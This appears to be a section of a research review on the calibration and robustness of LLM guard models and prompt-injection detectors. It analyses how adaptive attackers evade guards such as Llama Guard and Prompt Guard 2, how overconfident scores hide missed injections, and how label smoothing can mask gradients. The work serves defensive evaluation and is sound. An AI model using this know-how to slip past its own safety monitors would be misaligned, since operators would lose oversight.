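An evader chooses messages based on the scores the guard gives them. Unlike in ordinary shifts, *D* then depends on the guard, so no fixed correction can keep the equation true. The odds correction for a change in prevalence fails because it assumes that unsafe messages still get the same range of scores. Only a guard that never gave a safe and an unsafe message the same score would be immune, and it would already separate the two perfectly.

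An operator can still measure how often the classifier fails against a particular attacker who makes a stated amount of effort. This failure rate is a worst-case figure rather than an average, and a stronger attacker may evade the classifier more often.

### Guards on jailbreak prompts

Liu and colleagues tested guards on 602 HarmBench examples, each combining a jailbreak prompt with a chatbot's reply. For the six guards that label both prompts and replies, the table compares ECE on these examples with average ECE on ordinary prompts.

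| Guard | Ordinary prompts | Jailbreak prompts | Replies to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.285 | 0.693 | 0.308 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.229 | 0.596 | 0.244 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.161 | 0.462 | 0.208 |
| Aegis Defensive | 0.227 | 0.404 | 0.215 |
| Aegis Permissive | 0.220 | 0.544 | 0.121 |
| WildGuard | 0.144 | 0.349 | 0.131 |
| Average | 0.211 | 0.508 | 0.205 |

Every guard did worse on the prompts than on the replies. Liu and colleagues suggest that jailbreak prompts differ more from ordinary text than the replies do. An attacker also writes the prompt directly but can influence the reply only through the chatbot, and a harmful reply often has to state the harmful content plainly to be useful.

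WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% on the jailbreak prompts, the best of the six, but its ECE was 0.349. An F1 that high means at most 13.4% of its verdicts were wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.134 of the ECE, as the second section explained. If both figures describe the same verdicts, at least 0.215 must come from underconfidence, and an operator who sent uncertain cases to reviewers would be paying for many unnecessary reviews. The high ECE is therefore not evidence that WildGuard confidently let jailbreaks through.

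Temperature scaling lowered WildGuard's ECE on these prompts only to 0.343. On the replies, it helped some guards a great deal, cutting Llama Guard 3's ECE from 0.208 to 0.088, but it raised Aegis Permissive's from 0.121 to 0.167. The temperatures again came from XSTest, which contains no jailbreaks of this kind.

### Attacks that score close to zero

In a prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in a document, email or web page so that a language model reading the text will follow it. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three released detectors for such attacks: ProtectAI v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. These small text classifiers have a narrower task than the guards above, but applications use their scores in the same way.

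Biswas set each detector's threshold so that it would flag 1% of the harmless prompts in a standard benchmark, then kept that threshold on other data. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%. To measure how confident the misses were, Biswas defined severity as the average probability of "harmless" that a detector gave to the attacks it missed:

$$S = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M}(1-p_i)$$

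Here *M* is the set of missed attacks and *p<sub>i</sub>* is the score for attack *i*. If one detector scores all its missed attacks at 0.4 and another scores all of its own at 0.001, their severities are 0.6 and 0.999. A reviewer who checks uncertain cases could catch the misses scored at 0.4 but not those at 0.001.

Severity was between 0.99 and 1.00 in every test with at least ten misses, but this is largely because the thresholds were so low. A detector only misses attacks that score below its threshold, and the thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028, so severity had to be above 0.97 for all three detectors and above 0.996 for the larger Prompt Guard. The scores of the missed attacks are better evidence, since they averaged 0.01 or less in each of these tests and were well below the threshold in most.

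These misses were real security failures, because the attacks that the detectors missed worked about as often as those they caught. Biswas ran the hidden instructions on two open language models, which followed them 41% and 43% of the time. The two larger detectors missed 53% to 68% of the attacks that worked, and the smallest missed almost all of them.

When Biswas let an automated attacker adapt the injections to each detector, the miss rate rose from 59% to 99% for the larger Prompt Guard and from 65% to 87% for ProtectAI. Many of the adapted attacks no longer worked on the language model, but about one in six both worked and escaped detection. A more capable attacker would probably succeed more often.

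### How pooled calibration error hides the misses

The next table shows the results for instructions hidden in documents. Some of these instructions add harmful content, such as a scam, and others only change how the model behaves. "Error on attacks" is the average of 1 − *p* over all attacks, caught or missed.

| Detector | Instruction | Attacks missed | AUROC | ECE on all inputs | Error on attacks |
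|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | Harmful content | 65% | 0.444 | 0.188 | 0.759 |
| ProtectAI v2 | Changed behaviour | 69% | 0.424 | 0.239 | 0.850 |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | Harmful content | 22% | 0.894 | 0.062 | 0.907 |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | Changed behaviour | 69% | 0.625 | 0.159 | 0.997 |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | Harmful content | 90% | 0.694 | 0.066 | 0.982 |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | Changed behaviour | 97% | 0.585 | 0.159 | 0.995 |

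The larger Prompt Guard's low ECE on harmful content, 0.062, is only slightly lower than that of a detector that gives every input a score of zero. Only 60 of the 838 inputs were attacks, so that detector would have an ECE of 60/838, or 0.072, and catch none of them.

Biswas proves that if a detector confidently misses *m* attacks among *N* inputs, those misses add at most *m*/*N* to the pooled expected calibration error (ECE). Fifty missed attacks among a million messages add at most 0.00005, however low their scores. Adding correctly scored harmless messages shrinks this contribution but doesn't make the misses any less severe. Pooled ECE also gives a confident miss no more weight than an equally confident false alarm.

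The error on attacks counts only inputs already labelled "attack", so it is not a calibration error in the usual sense, although Biswas calls it one. Even a perfectly calibrated detector can do badly on it. For example, a detector that gave all 838 inputs a score of 0.072 would have a pooled ECE of zero but an error on attacks of 0.928, slightly worse than Prompt Guard's 0.907. The measure shows that attacks get low scores, which matters to an operator, but not whether the probabilities are accurate. It should therefore be reported alongside the miss rate and ECE, not in place of them.

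A detector can give attacks low scores that are still usually higher than the scores it gives harmless text. Biswas also had a general language model, Qwen2.5 7B, judge the inputs. It missed 81% of the attacks that changed behaviour, but its AUROC was 0.909, so a lower threshold could have caught many more. The three dedicated detectors ranked these attacks poorly. Even when Biswas reset their thresholds on the harmless documents from the same test, allowing 1% false alarms, they missed 96% to 100% of the attacks. Recalibration can correct the language model's scores, but the dedicated detectors need better training.

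### What a temperature can do for a missed attack

Temperature scaling can raise the score of a missed attack, but it also raises the scores of harmless messages. The table shows how it changes the scores of a missed attack that starts at 0.001, a harmless message that starts at 0.01 and a detected attack that starts at 0.99.

| Temperature | Missed attack | Harmless message | Detected attack |
|---|---|---|---|
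| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 8.15 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

Raising the missed attack's score to 0.3 takes a temperature of about 8, which also lowers the detected attack's score to 0.64. The harmless message still scores higher than the missed attack, so a reviewer working down from the highest scores would see the harmless message first. Reviewing everything above 0.3 would select the same messages as reviewing everything that originally scored above 0.001.

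A fitted temperature would probably be lower than 8. If almost all the messages used for fitting are harmless and score near zero, a temperature of 8 makes all those scores much less confident, which greatly increases log loss. Adding many attacks to the fitting data would raise the temperature but make the scores wrong for ordinary traffic.

### Smoothed labels and hidden gradients

Researchers have tested label smoothing against attacks since at least 2019, mostly on photographs. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (Goibert, 2019) reported that the technique made image classifiers harder to fool on several datasets. Later work suggests that some of this apparent protection is an artifact of the tests.

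Many attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, which indicates how a small change to the input would affect the output. If training makes the gradient misleading, an attack can fail even though the classifier is still easy to fool. Fu, Chen and colleagues found this pattern on CIFAR-10 in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020). Their network trained with label smoothing kept 75% accuracy under a standard attack that reduced an ordinary network to zero. Three stronger attacks cut the smoothed network's accuracy to 25%, 7% and 0.15%, while two networks trained on attacked images kept 49% to 53%.

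Fu and colleagues also took images altered to fool an ordinary network and gave them to the smoothed one, which classified as few as 8% correctly. Smoothing had only made the mistakes harder to find by following the smoothed network's own gradient. They used ε = 0.9, which leaves the correct class with a target of only 0.19, and saw little apparent protection below about 0.3, so the usual setting of 0.1 might not produce any. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) found that smoothing can inflate measured robustness in the same way when developers combine it with training on attacked images.

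Extreme confidence can create the same illusion in text classifiers. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) lowered the temperature of a film-review classifier until its confidence in every verdict was close to 100%. Its accuracy under four attacks rose from 18–31% to 38–66%. Changing the temperature can't change a verdict, so the classifier was no harder to fool. The attacks failed more often because they no longer had the small differences in score that guided them. When the researchers rescaled the scores before running the attacks, accuracy fell back to 18–31%. An overconfident guard can therefore look more robust than it is, so an operator should repeat any attack test with rescaled scores.

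Their classifier became somewhat harder to fool when they trained it at a very high temperature, which makes the model push its logits further apart. After rescaling, its accuracy under the four attacks was 27–36%, compared with 19–32% when trained at an ordinary temperature. Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell by one percentage point. They did not test label smoothing in the main experiments.

Yang, Dan and colleagues (2022) tested label smoothing against attacks on text in *In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing*. They fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, on film reviews and other tasks with ε = 0.45. The table shows how often three attacks succeeded on one set of film reviews and how confident the model was when they did. We calculated the last column by undoing the smoothing with the formula from the third section.

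| Information available to the attack | Success, hard labels | Success, smoothed | Confidence, hard labels | Confidence, smoothed | Smoothed, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 96% | 89% | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Outputs only | 57% | 53% | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Gradients | 86% | 54% | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

Smoothing helped against all three attacks, but it helped most against the one that used gradients, as we would expect if the gradients had become misleading. The gains were usually smaller when Yang and colleagues trained the model on one dataset and tested it on another.

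They also conclude that label smoothing reduces overconfident mistakes. But with ε = 0.45 and two classes, the highest training target is 0.775, so the model is less confident about everything. Undoing the smoothing removes at least three quarters of the drop in confidence. Two of the attacks also stopped as soon as the verdict changed, when the model's confidence in the wrong answer was likely to be low. An attacker who wanted to avoid review could continue past that point to raise that confidence.

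### Teaching a classifier to doubt altered inputs

Developers can also reserve soft labels for inputs that someone has altered. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, did this with images. They searched for changes that made their network as confident as possible in a wrong answer, then trained it on the altered images with the target

$$t = \lambda\,(\text{hard label}) + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda = (1-d)^{10}$$

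where *K* is the number of classes and *d* the size of the change, from 0 for none to 1 for the largest change allowed. With two classes, the correct label's target falls from 1 to 0.67 at *d* = 0.1 and is practically 0.5 at *d* = 0.5. In use, the system rejects images with low confidence, with a threshold that keeps 99% of the unaltered images it classifies correctly.

This worked well against some attacks that were not used in training. On photographs of house numbers, the error rate among accepted images was 29.0% for one of these attacks, compared with 99.4% for a network trained on attacked images with their original hard labels. On CIFAR-10, however, the error rate was 92.4% when the attack's changes to the images were twice as large as in training, hardly better than the other network's 93.7%.

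Most of the attacks in the evaluation adapted to the defence by trying to maximise confidence in a wrong answer. With changes of the same size as in training, the most successful single attempt on the house-number images produced an error rate of 23.6%. Counting the worst result for each image across all 84 attempts raised the rate to 39.1%, so testing with a single attempt would have made the system look much safer than it was.

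The method doesn't transfer easily to text, because changing one word can turn a harmless request into a harmful one, while a tiny change to an image leaves its content the same. Developers would also have to decide how to label a disguised request for bomb instructions. Labeling it 0.5 would send similar requests to a reviewer, while labeling it 1 would block them. An attacker who knew how to trigger low confidence could also flood the reviewers with requests.

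Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, used attacks only to decide how much to smooth each label. They found that image classifiers were most overconfident about images that a small change could flip to another class, so they sorted the training images into ten groups by how easily this happened. They then adjusted each group's smoothing whenever the classifier's confidence on held-out images in that group differed from its accuracy. On CIFAR-10 images with noise, blur and similar faults, ECE was 0.167 with hard labels, 0.101 with uniform smoothing and 0.064 with their method. They measured calibration on clean and degraded images but not under attack, so the results show better calibration under ordinary shift but don't show resistance to an evader. *What Are Effective Labels for Augmented Data* (2023) smooths the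 label of each altered training image according to how far the image is from the original, and reports gains in calibration and robustness.

### The gap for text guards

The closest recent test of guard models is in *Guarding the Meaning*, which trained them on scores pooled across paraphrases. It then tested them on replies reworded in styles absent from training, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. These rewordings were not designed to fool a particular guard model, so the test is easier than an attack.

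The paper concludes that the gains carry over to new styles, but the results are mixed for confident verdicts, where an operator would worry most. Among replies that the 8B Llama Guard 3 had confidently called safe, the share with at least one rewording that flipped the verdict rose from 6.5% before training to 10.0% after. For the 8B Granite Guardian, it rose from 18.9% to 26.9%. Confident "unsafe" verdicts became more stable for both guards. The figures don't show which verdict was right, so some of the new flips may be corrections.

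None of the studies discussed here trains one version of a guard on hard labels and another on soft labels, then attacks both. A fair comparison would calibrate both guards first and let the attacker adapt to each separately. It would also test each guard on attacks that fooled the other, since Fu and colleagues used this method to show that the protection from smoothing was only apparent.
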